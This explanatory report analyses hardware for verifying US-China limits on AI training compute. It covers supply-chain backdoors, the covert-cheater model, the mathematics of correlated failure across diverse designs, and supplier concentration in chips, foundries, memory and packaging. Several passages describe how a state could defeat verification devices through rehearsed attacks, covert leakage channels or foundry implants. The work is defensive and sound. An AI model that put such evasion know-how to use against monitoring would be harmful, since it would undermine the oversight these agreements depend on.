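# Supplier and National Limits on Diversity in AI Verification Hardware

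## What hardware would check an AI agreement, and why does it matter who makes it?

AI verification hardware is equipment that lets one party check how another party uses its AI chips. Researchers have designed it, so far mostly on paper, for agreements between states that compete in AI and have little reason to trust each other, above all the United States and China. It includes security features inside the AI chips, small chips that guard cryptographic keys, and monitoring devices in data centres. The makers matter because anyone who designs or manufactures a device can leave a weakness in it, by accident or on purpose. To reduce that risk, many proposals use devices from several makers to check one another, which works only if the devices do not share a weakness.

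China and the United States have no agreement with such checks yet. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

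### One agreement, two roles

Suppose the United States and China go further and agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and for the most advanced models it uses thousands of specialised chips for months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, calls such a limit a compute threshold. The parties can state it as a total number of arithmetic operations or as a processing speed.

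Each government now has to confirm that data centres it does not control are following the rule. In a Chinese data centre, China is the prover, which runs the hardware and must show that it keeps the rule, and the United States is the verifier, which checks. In an American data centre, the roles are reversed. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements put every state in both roles, so a government that wants thorough checks abroad will probably have to accept them at home.

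What would the American side need to find out? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four questions:

- whether the work that China declares really took place as declared;
- whether that work obeys the rule;
- whether the declared data centres also did work that China did not declare;
- whether China has AI data centres that it never declared at all.

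Counting chips resolves little of this. Harack and colleagues report that observers cannot yet reliably tell what kind of work a data centre is doing from fine-grained power readings, even when the operator isn't trying to disguise it.

Inspectors could answer most of these questions by reading everything on the machines, but no government is likely to allow that. The model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training code and the users' data are what a rival would most like to steal. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, since effective inspections would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

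A hardware device inside the data centre may avoid this problem by processing the secret material there and letting only a short result out. The result is often a hash, a short string computed from a large body of data. A rival cannot feasibly recover the data from the hash. But if the prover later produces the data inside a guarded facility, the verifier can have the hash recomputed there to confirm that the data are the same.

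### Three kinds of hardware

The first place to look for evidence is the AI accelerator, a chip built to train and run AI models. Some accelerators already have useful security features. Secure boot is meant to ensure that the chip runs only approved system software. If the chip also holds a private key that its owner cannot read, it can sign statements, called attestations, about what it is and what software it runs. Confidential computing lets several parties supply encrypted data that the hardware decrypts only for a program they have all approved. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced versions of it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chip with these features could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data.

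Checks built into the AI chip itself are closer to the computation than any outside instrument. But the same chip then does the work and produces the evidence about it, and chip designers have usually put speed ahead of security. Flaws in the circuitry are also hard to fix after manufacture. One study estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

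Security chips, which are much smaller, store keys and sign statements. Common types include secure elements and trusted platform modules. A security chip often serves as the root of trust, the part of a device that every later check assumes is working correctly, so a stolen key does a lot of damage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an accelerator that proves its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world. Anyone who extracted its key could make the accelerator appear to be somewhere else. The paper also describes a related but larger device, a secure processor that sits beside the accelerator and controls, for example, which other chips the accelerator can communicate with.

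Monitoring equipment stays outside the accelerator. A network tap copies or fingerprints the traffic on a data-centre link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would send the verifier only hashes, and the verifier could later pick some at random and demand the matching data for inspection in a secure facility. Other devices measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions power meters that detect tampering and attest to their own readings, so even a meter may need a security chip.

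Engineers can fit this equipment to AI chips already in use. It also may not need the most advanced manufacturing, which should widen the choice of makers. But it is less precise, because an outside device has to infer what the accelerator is doing. Taps between servers also have to handle large volumes of data. At 100 gigabytes a second, one link would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

### Where the hardware fits among other checks

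Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions on its own. Three use technical devices: security features in the accelerators, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

The human layers could start soonest, although nobody knows how well they would hold up against a small, loyal group of cheats. The technical layers need years of work, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until that work is done. The expert estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected for hardware-based checks between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

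The six layers are supposed to be "largely independent", but for the three technical ones, that depends on where the chips come from. The sensor layer, for instance, includes power meters and also needs a trusted set of computers on which the verifier can re-run samples of the declared work. If those computers, the taps and the accelerators all contained the same flawed circuit, one attack might get through three layers. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate devices fail together.

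### Two fears that pull in opposite directions

The verifier fears hardware that lets violations through, such as a tap that skips some of the traffic or an accelerator that signs a false account of its work. The prover fears hardware that leaks its models and data. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the worst case on both sides, where each party is a government acting together with all its domestic companies and has the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world.

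Information can leak without an obvious connection. Cankaya and colleagues list several hidden routes, including the timing of data packets and the padding bytes that bring short packets up to a minimum length. A device could even leak one bit by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

Measures that reassure one party tend to worry the other. More detailed power readings would help the verifier, but Harack and colleagues cite evidence that a spy could use readings taken a thousand times a second to extract data from an accelerator, even with confidential computing switched on. Coarser readings remove that danger but give the verifier less information. Similarly, encryption protects the prover's traffic but makes a network tap useless unless the prover shares the key.

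Choosing who makes the tap raises the same conflict. The US government would have reason to doubt a tap built by a Chinese company for a Chinese data centre, and an American tap would worry the Chinese government just as much.

### Why the two sides cannot simply agree on one device

It is hard to make a single device that both governments trust, though that would be the natural way to check an agreement. The path of one chip from design to data centre shows why.

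For a processor, the designer first chooses an instruction set, the set of commands that the processor understands, such as x86, Arm or RISC-V. Engineers then describe the chip's logic in a specialised programming language, rarely starting from scratch. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes that many chip makers rely on circuit designs from other companies. Chip makers also reuse their own older work. These earlier designs and licences form the chip's design lineage, and a flaw in one of the earlier designs can appear in products sold under different names. Design tools, also called electronic design automation (EDA) software, turn the logical description into a layout that a factory can manufacture. Running them for a single modern design may occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

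The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. One foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Other firms may package the chip, distribute it and build it into a server. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, assumes that an attacker could have compromised any company along this route. Any of them might add a backdoor, a weakness planted for later use.

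Inspecting finished chips offers little protection against sabotage. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no sabotage in a sample does not show that the other chips are safe. Some sabotage may be undetectable even under a microscope. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers altered only the chemical doping of the silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout.

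Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about destructive inspection. They suggest taking apart a random sample of chips and, to save time, scanning only the parts that matter for security. Whether that is enough seems to depend on how many chips an attacker has to alter. If a cheat requires altering thousands of chips, a random sample has a good chance of including one, but it will almost certainly miss a single altered chip that lets an attacker into the whole system.

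The two states could also build the chip together. Building leading-edge chips jointly would expose the trade secrets of companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, whose home governments would resist it. Simpler chips from older production lines are a better prospect. But according to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips.

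So the proposals use several devices from different makers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could run the same computation on hardware from different suppliers, so that a backdoor in one would show up as a disagreement between the results. Cankaya wants "no single chain of trust" and would ideally build each network tap from several minimal devices with separate supply chains, then compare their outputs. Engineers call this approach design diversity, in which differently designed devices do the same job so that one flaw does not defeat them all.

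Matching results from two devices are good evidence only if nothing has corrupted both in the same way, and different brand names do not guarantee that. Rival designers may have their chips made at the same foundry. Chips from different foundries may contain the same licensed circuit or have been laid out with the same design tools.

### A cheater who wants to stay unseen

Diversity would be worth less if every device had to withstand every possible attack. Most of these proposals can ask for less, because a state that cheats on an agreement usually wants to look as if it were keeping it. Cankaya takes this covert-adversary assumption from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. In their model, a party has no reason to cheat when

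probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating.

If a state would lose twenty times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 5% should deter it. Random checks can provide a much higher chance. When a fraction *p* of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a prover that falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are in total.

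The assumption also explains why using hardware from several makers is appealing. Unlike an open attacker, who can try again after each failure, a covert one may have only one chance. To stay hidden, it has to fool every device at once and make them all produce matching, plausible results, because one device that behaves differently is enough to start an investigation.

This reasoning has two weak points. First, as Cankaya concedes, an attacker can secretly build a copy of the system and use only attacks that have worked reliably on it. This rehearsal is far more useful when devices share flaws, because one well-practised attack could then defeat several of them without causing a mismatch. Second, devices that nobody has tampered with also make errors. If a cheater can pass off a mismatch as a malfunction, being caught does it little harm, but if the verifier treats every fault as a violation,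 the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya would therefore have both sides test the system for false alarms first and agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

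## How much does a second supplier add when two designs can fail together?

Suppose that network taps from different makers each miss a violation one time in 100. If their failures are independent, meaning that one tap is no more likely to fail when others have failed, two taps will both miss the violation one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), and three will all miss it one time in a million. Separately designed devices seldom fail independently, even when their designers have had no contact.

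Engineers worked out the reason in the 1980s, while deciding how far to trust software in aircraft and nuclear plants. One method was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped for very high reliability based on the same multiplication of failure probabilities.

### Why separate designs fail together

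Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Imagine all the designs that different teams might produce from one specification. For any situation *x*, such as an unusual pattern of traffic, let θ(*x*) be the share of those designs that would fail in it. Now pick two designs at random. In situation *x* each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the situations that arise gives

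P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs across situations. The second step follows from the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², where (E[θ])² is the naive product. Variance is never negative, so the naive product is either right or too optimistic, and it is right only if every situation is equally hard.

For example, if θ is 0.1 in a tenth of situations and 0 in the rest, the average failure rate is still 0.01, but the chance that both designs fail is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times what it would be if failures were independent. The first design fails only in situations where θ is 0.1, so once it has failed, the second fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01.

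The same average can hide much better or much worse cases:

| Where designs fail | Average failure rate | Both fail | Gain from a second design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every situation defeats 1% of designs | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| A tenth of situations defeat 10% of designs | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 times |
| A hundredth of situations defeat all designs | 0.01 | 0.01 | none |

Knowing how often each type of device fails is therefore not enough to tell which row applies. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between failures rather than assume there is none.

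The mathematics also holds for physical equipment. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for that type of pump, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

Adding more designs reduces failures, but more slowly than it would if the designs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a distribution of θ that they thought plausible, since they had no data to estimate one. In their example, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would have cut it by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

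Voting can even do harm, because if some situation causes 60% of designs to fail, a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority. A verifier that investigates every disagreement avoids this problem but has more false alarms. For example, two devices that each independently make an error 1% of the time will disagree in nearly 2% of cases.

### Forcing the designs to differ

So far the designs differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or test methods. Each method, A or B, then has its own θ, and covariance takes the place of variance:

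P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If those situations tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails together less often than two independent designs would.

Suppose A and B each have a 10% chance of failing in a tenth of situations, the hard ones, and never fail elsewhere. If both have the same hard situations, the chance of joint failure is 0.001, as before. If half of A's hard situations are also hard for B, it is 0.0005. If a tenth are, it is 0.0001, the naive figure, and if none are, the two never fail together.

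Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance between two designs' failures in a real system. They think the covariance is more likely to be positive, but smaller than for two teams that work the same way. If so, forcing the designs to differ should help on average, as long as the two methods are about equally good.

An unreliable second supplier can cancel the benefit. If A is unchanged and B fails 20% of the time in every situation, B's failures are unrelated to A's, and the two fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Two separately developed designs of type A would fail together with probability 0.001. A verifier that picks a much less reliable supplier purely for its nationality could therefore increase the risk of joint failure.

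### A shared dependency sets a floor

Safety engineers often use a simpler calculation, the beta-factor model. They attribute a fraction β of each device's failures to a cause that all the devices share and treat the rest as independent, a split that ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes. They also assume that the shared cause, whenever it occurs, disables every device at once. For *n* devices that each fail with probability *p*,

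P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part of the failure probability is 0.001 and each device's own part is 0.009. Two devices fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, about one-ninth the probability that a single device fails. Three devices fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.00100, so the third supplier reduces the risk by only about 7%. Adding more suppliers with the same dependency cannot bring the risk below 0.001.

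A third supplier without the dependency would add far more. If its failures are independent of those of the first two, all three fail together with probability 0.00108 × 0.01, or about one in 90,000. A buyer should therefore ask what a new supplier shares with the existing ones before asking how reliable it is.

The benefit of a second device depends heavily on β. Littlewood cites a 1981 hardware study with some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. At 0.4, adding the second device in this example gives only a 2.5-fold improvement. Verification hardware still exists mostly as designs, so it has no failure record from which to estimate β.

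Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as devices improve, because removing a device's own faults may leave the shared ones in place. If better engineering cuts each device's chance of failing on its own from 0.009 to 0.0009 and does nothing about the shared cause, each device becomes about five times more reliable, but the chance that two fail together falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

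*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and checked the results against a reference program.

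Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply this would have happened about 126 times. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these tended to be the subtle ones. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Neither distance between programmers nor experience did much to prevent shared faults. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, and a programmer with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a student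 with no professional experience.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They wrote that they had shown only that the failures were not independent for this one problem, and had never claimed that the method was useless. Their data show a clear benefit from voting: a single program failed on average 700 times in a million tests, while three programs with a majority vote failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once. A later NASA study of 20 programs also found dependent failures, but majority voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

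These are averages, but a buyer gets one particular combination. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some trios in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

According to the reply, many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the code. Two chips with no circuit in common could presumably fail together in the same way. Searching their designs for shared components would therefore find some dependencies and miss others, which makes independence hard to establish by comparing designs.

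Part of the dispute was over what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several programs make the same error at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority answer has failed too. That rule suits a missile defence system, which must act, but a verifier can investigate a disagreement. Counts of coincident failures may therefore overstate how often accidental errors would go undetected when devices are compared.

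The result also held for programs written by AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the agents the original specification and accepted 48 of their programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Among pairs of programs from different coding tools in which both had failures, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was that many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

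Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It was very effective against unusually bad programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419 times. But it could not correct an error when two members of a trio had made the same mistake, much as redundancy does not protect against shared failures in the beta-factor model.

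Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. Using different models therefore helped, but more than half of the possible improvement was still not achieved.

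### An attacker chooses the situation

These figures are all averages over situations that arise at random, which is appropriate for hazards like radar echoes or bad weather. An attacker looks for the situations in which the devices fail, so the averages understate the risk from an attack.

Take 1,000 equally likely situations, of which 100 are hard, with θ = 0.1. Two designs fail together in a random situation with probability 0.001, as in the first example. Now let the attacker try all 100 hard situations on copies of the devices, the kind of rehearsal that worries Cankaya. One situation that defeats both designs is enough. If mistakes in different situations arise independently, the chance that at least one exists is

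1 − (1 − 0.1²)^100 ≈ 63%.

The attacker would almost certainly succeed against a single design, but would have only about a 10% chance against three. Diversity still helps here, and the third supplier adds a lot, but only because the example gives each maker a separate chance of making a mistake.

A backdoor is even harder to describe with a failure rate. Its designer might make it open only on receiving one particular 128-bit message, which random testing would almost never produce. The device could pass a million tests under ordinary conditions and still be open to anyone who knew the message. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about accidental faults: a program's measured reliability applies only to the conditions of the test.

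### Independent against what?

Whether two devices are independent depends on the fault class, meaning the kind of cause that might make them fail. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Having three parts is good protection if one wears out, but it didn't protect against the vibration.

Four chip brands that use one foundry count as four sources against errors in the brands' own designs, but as only one against an implant that someone adds at the factory. If four foundries make the same design, they count as one source against design errors and four against a factory implant. Littlewood's hardware model allows for both kinds of diversity, because its components may differ in design or only in how their makers produce and test them.

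The table gives the largest number of independent sources that a buyer could count in each case:

| Fault class | Four brands, one foundry | One design, four foundries |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a brand's own circuitry | 4 | 1 |
| Implant added at the foundry | 1 | 4 |
| Flaw in a licensed circuit that every chip contains | 1 | 1 |

Even the fours are upper limits, since Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to separate design teams with nothing visible in common.

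The chance that all brands fail together tends to depend mostly on the type of fault they are most likely to share. Suppose that each brand has a 1% chance of a serious design flaw and each foundry has a 0.1% chance of an implant that affects everything it makes, all independently. With four brands, design flaws would defeat all of them at once only one time in 100 million. But if the four share a foundry, an implant would defeat them all one time in 1,000, and adding more brands at that foundry would not change that. Two brands with separate foundries would both fail about 0.011² of the time, or roughly one time in 8,000, so on these assumptions they are about eight times less likely to fail together than the four.

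## How many independent sources of AI accelerators are there?

Outside China, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the advanced AI accelerators, and TSMC makes the main accelerators of all four. A buyer can therefore choose between their designs but not between foundries. Accelerators also depend on lithography machines, memory, packaging and design tools, and a small group of companies supplies each of these.

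### Counting suppliers of unequal size

A list of names overstates diversity when one supplier sells most of the chips. Economists correct for this with the effective number of suppliers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

With equal shares, N is the number of suppliers. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 1.5, so the two small suppliers together raise N by only about 0.5. The sum of the squared shares is also the chance that two chips picked at random come from the same supplier, here 66%.

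The effective number is most useful for accelerators that are already installed, because a verifier can't choose the hardware in the prover's data centres. The plain count matters more when a verifier buys its own computers for re-running work, because it can order equal numbers from every maker, whatever their market shares.

### Four designers, unequal in size

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many accelerators each company sells and converts them to a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In July to September 2025, its last complete quarter, Nvidia had 63% of the computing power sold excluding Huawei, Google 21%, Amazon 10% and AMD 5%. These shares give an effective number of suppliers of 2.2.

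The answer changes with the unit. The same data give these results:

| What is counted | Nvidia's share | Effective number of designers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 41% | 3.1 |
| Computing power | 63% | 2.2 |
| Estimated cost | 83% | 1.4 |

Nvidia's chips are more powerful than average and much more expensive. Computing power is the natural unit for an agreement that limits computation, but the number of chips would matter more to an inspector who picks chips at random.

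These shares are more than a year old, and the market has grown quickly since. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, so its share has fallen only if its rivals grew faster. Earlier growth barely changed concentration. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the computing power sold by these four companies more than quadrupled, but the effective number rose from 2.1 to 2.2.

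Some of the accelerators also depend on a second company for part of their design. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU accelerators, but according to Epoch AI, Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Broadcom could therefore introduce a flaw that Google's architects never see. According to The Machine Behind AI, an online guide, Broadcom also works on Meta's accelerators, while Marvell works with Amazon and Microsoft. By the guide's rough figures, Broadcom has 70% of this custom-chip business and Marvell has 25%, which gives an effective number of about 1.8 suppliers.

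Google and Amazon also design chips mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in TPUs. If an agreement required Google to account for its training, any TPU attestation would come from a chip that Google itself designed. A foreign verifier would probably give it less weight than one might expect for a chip independent of Nvidia.

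### One foundry and one maker of printing machines

TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung had 6.4%, and China's SMIC had 5%. Without SMIC, the effective number of foundries is about 1.6. TSMC's share is smaller if the industry is defined to include companies that manufacture their own chips. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected it to reach 44% this year under that definition.

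Both figures cover every kind of chip, including simple ones for cars and household appliances. For the accelerators of the four big designers, the effective number is 1. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* attributes their processor wafers to two families of TSMC production processes, called 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre. These names mark generations of technology and no longer describe the size of any part of the chip. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 all come from the 5-nanometre family, so these three brands share a manufacturer and much of the manufacturing process.

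Foundries print the finest patterns on such chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier, so the effective number is again 1. Samsung and Intel buy the same machines, so moving production away from TSMC does not remove this dependency.

It would be hard to plant a backdoor through ASML, though. A lithography machine copies a pattern from a template called a mask, and its maker normally has no access to the customer's layout. Malicious control software might spoil the printing in places, but adding a working circuit would be far harder. Defects and interrupted deliveries are more likely shared problems. A foundry's monopoly is more worrying because the foundry receives the whole layout and handles the wafer at every step.

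### Memory, packaging and design tools

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips placed next to the processor, is divided more evenly among suppliers than any other manufacturing stage. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. The effective number of suppliers was therefore 2.6, up from 2.1 a year earlier.

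The two Korean companies' HBM revenues have since drawn closer. Bernstein analysts used regional export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

Memory suppliers and foundries overlap. Each memory stack has a base die, a chip at the bottom that connects the memory to the processor. For HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, Samsung makes this die on its own 4-nanometre line, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). SK hynix gets its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, so an accelerator with SK hynix memory can have TSMC-made chips at both ends of the connection. A compromised base die could read or change any data that passes through it, including model weights, unless the processor encrypts the data first.

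Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a silicon interposer, which Epoch AI describes as a thin wiring layer with very short, dense connections. I-Connect007's *Too Important to Ignore* finds that virtually all flagship AI accelerators use CoWoS.

Other companies do some of this work. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 510,000 of the 595,000 CoWoS wafers Nvidia needs in 2026, or 86%. DIGITIMES forecasts from the same summer imply that TSMC would have about 72% of this year's capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging, if its capacity grew steadily. If one rival had all the rest, these shares would give an effective number of suppliers between 1.3 and 1.7. TSMC's share may now be higher, since Zeng reports a target of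 125,000 wafers a month, well above the 88,000 that DIGITIMES expected by the end of the year.

Even these figures may overstate the number of independent packagers. TrendForce explains that CoWoS has two steps, attaching the chips to the interposer wafer and then mounting the result on a base called a substrate. An outside company that does only the second step receives the interposer with the processor and memory already attached.

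The main suppliers of chip design tools are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. If a designer of advanced chips can choose only among these three, the effective number of suppliers is at most 3. But market shares are misleading here, because designers often use several tools in sequence. If a chip is designed with tools from all three companies, a fault in any of those tools could affect it.

Synopsys and Cadence also license ready-made circuits, as does Arm, which is best known for its processor cores. The largest accelerator designers design many of their own circuits. A company's overall share of the market for licensed circuits is not a useful measure, because the company may dominate one type, such as memory connections, and be absent from another. To check whether chips share licensed circuits, a buyer would need a list of the circuits in each chip, which designers rarely publish.

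| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | Share of the largest | Effective number | Fault that a shared supplier could spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | 63% | 2.2 | Error or backdoor in the chip's logic |
| Physical design of custom chips | Broadcom, Marvell | About 70% | 1.8 | Error or backdoor added during layout |
| Foundry for the four designers | TSMC | About 100% | 1.0 | Implant added during manufacture |
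| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 1.0 | Printing defect or interrupted supply |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50% | 2.6 | Circuit that reads or alters stored data |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and some outside packagers | 72–86% | 1.3–1.7 | Implant in the wiring between chips |
| Design tools | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | At least a third | At most 3 | Unwanted change to the layout |
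| Licensed circuits | Synopsys, Cadence, Arm | Differs by circuit | Differs by circuit | The same flawed circuit in several brands |

### Why the narrowest stage sets the limit

Suppose a verifier buys a set of accelerators, and *k* companies carried out a given stage of their production. If one of those companies is compromised, every chip it handled may be too. The set therefore contains at most *k* independent sources with respect to faults from that stage, however many brands it includes. If an attacker can choose which stage to compromise, the limit for the whole set is the smallest *k* among the stages where an attack is practical.

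If a verifier uses one accelerator from each of the four big designers, *k* is 4 for design but 1 for the foundry. Having many sources at one stage does not make up for having few at another, so averaging the effective numbers in the table would not measure the verifier's exposure.

Accelerators from different brands can depend on the same memory supplier. With three HBM makers and four accelerators, at least two of the accelerators must have memory from the same company if each uses a single supplier. Two accelerators of the same model may also contain memory from different companies. The verifier would therefore have to find out who supplied the parts of each individual chip, since its brand isn't enough to identify them.

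Different designs do make a corrupt foundry's task harder, because an implant that works in an Nvidia chip will not work unchanged in a TPU. To compromise chips from all four brands, saboteurs at the foundry would have to study four designs and build four implants. If the verifier compares the chips' outputs, the implants would also have to produce matching false results. But TSMC's staff would already have all four layouts, and a government able to coerce the company might be willing to pay for the work.

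If a stage has only one supplier, an alternative to adding another is to check that supplier more closely. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews ways to detect tampering from design through manufacture and finds that none gives enough protection by itself. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for chips whose compromise would do the most harm, and suggests neutral inspection bodies to overcome the industry's secrecy. Such a body could start with very few companies.

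### New foundries

Samsung and Intel are the most immediate alternatives to TSMC. Both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Intel's was a laptop processor, Panther Lake, and Samsung's was a phone processor, the Exynos 2600.

Success with those chips does not guarantee success with accelerators, which are usually much larger. In a common model of manufacturing defects, the share of chips with no defects is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of chips measuring one square centimetre would have no defects, but only 20% of chips measuring eight square centimetres. Designers can make some defective chips usable by switching off the damaged parts. Counterpoint Research still describes Samsung's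 yield, the share of its chips that work, as the key to winning orders for its 2-nanometre process.

If Samsung or Intel made an existing accelerator, the chip would come from a different factory but keep the same logic, so any mistake or backdoor in that logic would remain. Engineers would have to redo the layout for the new production process, which might remove some layout errors and introduce others.

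Intel also designs accelerators, but TSMC makes its Gaudi 3, so buying that chip would add a fifth design without adding a foundry.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is developing a 2-nanometre process with IBM and plans mass production in 2027. It could eventually give buyers another factory under separate ownership, but it has not yet produced large accelerators in volume.

The benefit of a second foundry depends on which chip designer moves production to it. Based on 2025 shares of computing power, moving all of AMD's production away from TSMC would raise the effective number of foundries from 1 to only 1.1. Moving all of Google's would raise it to 1.5, and moving half of Nvidia's would raise it to about 1.8. But for a verifier that needs only a few independent computers, AMD's move would be almost as useful as Nvidia's, because either would make chips from a second foundry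 available.

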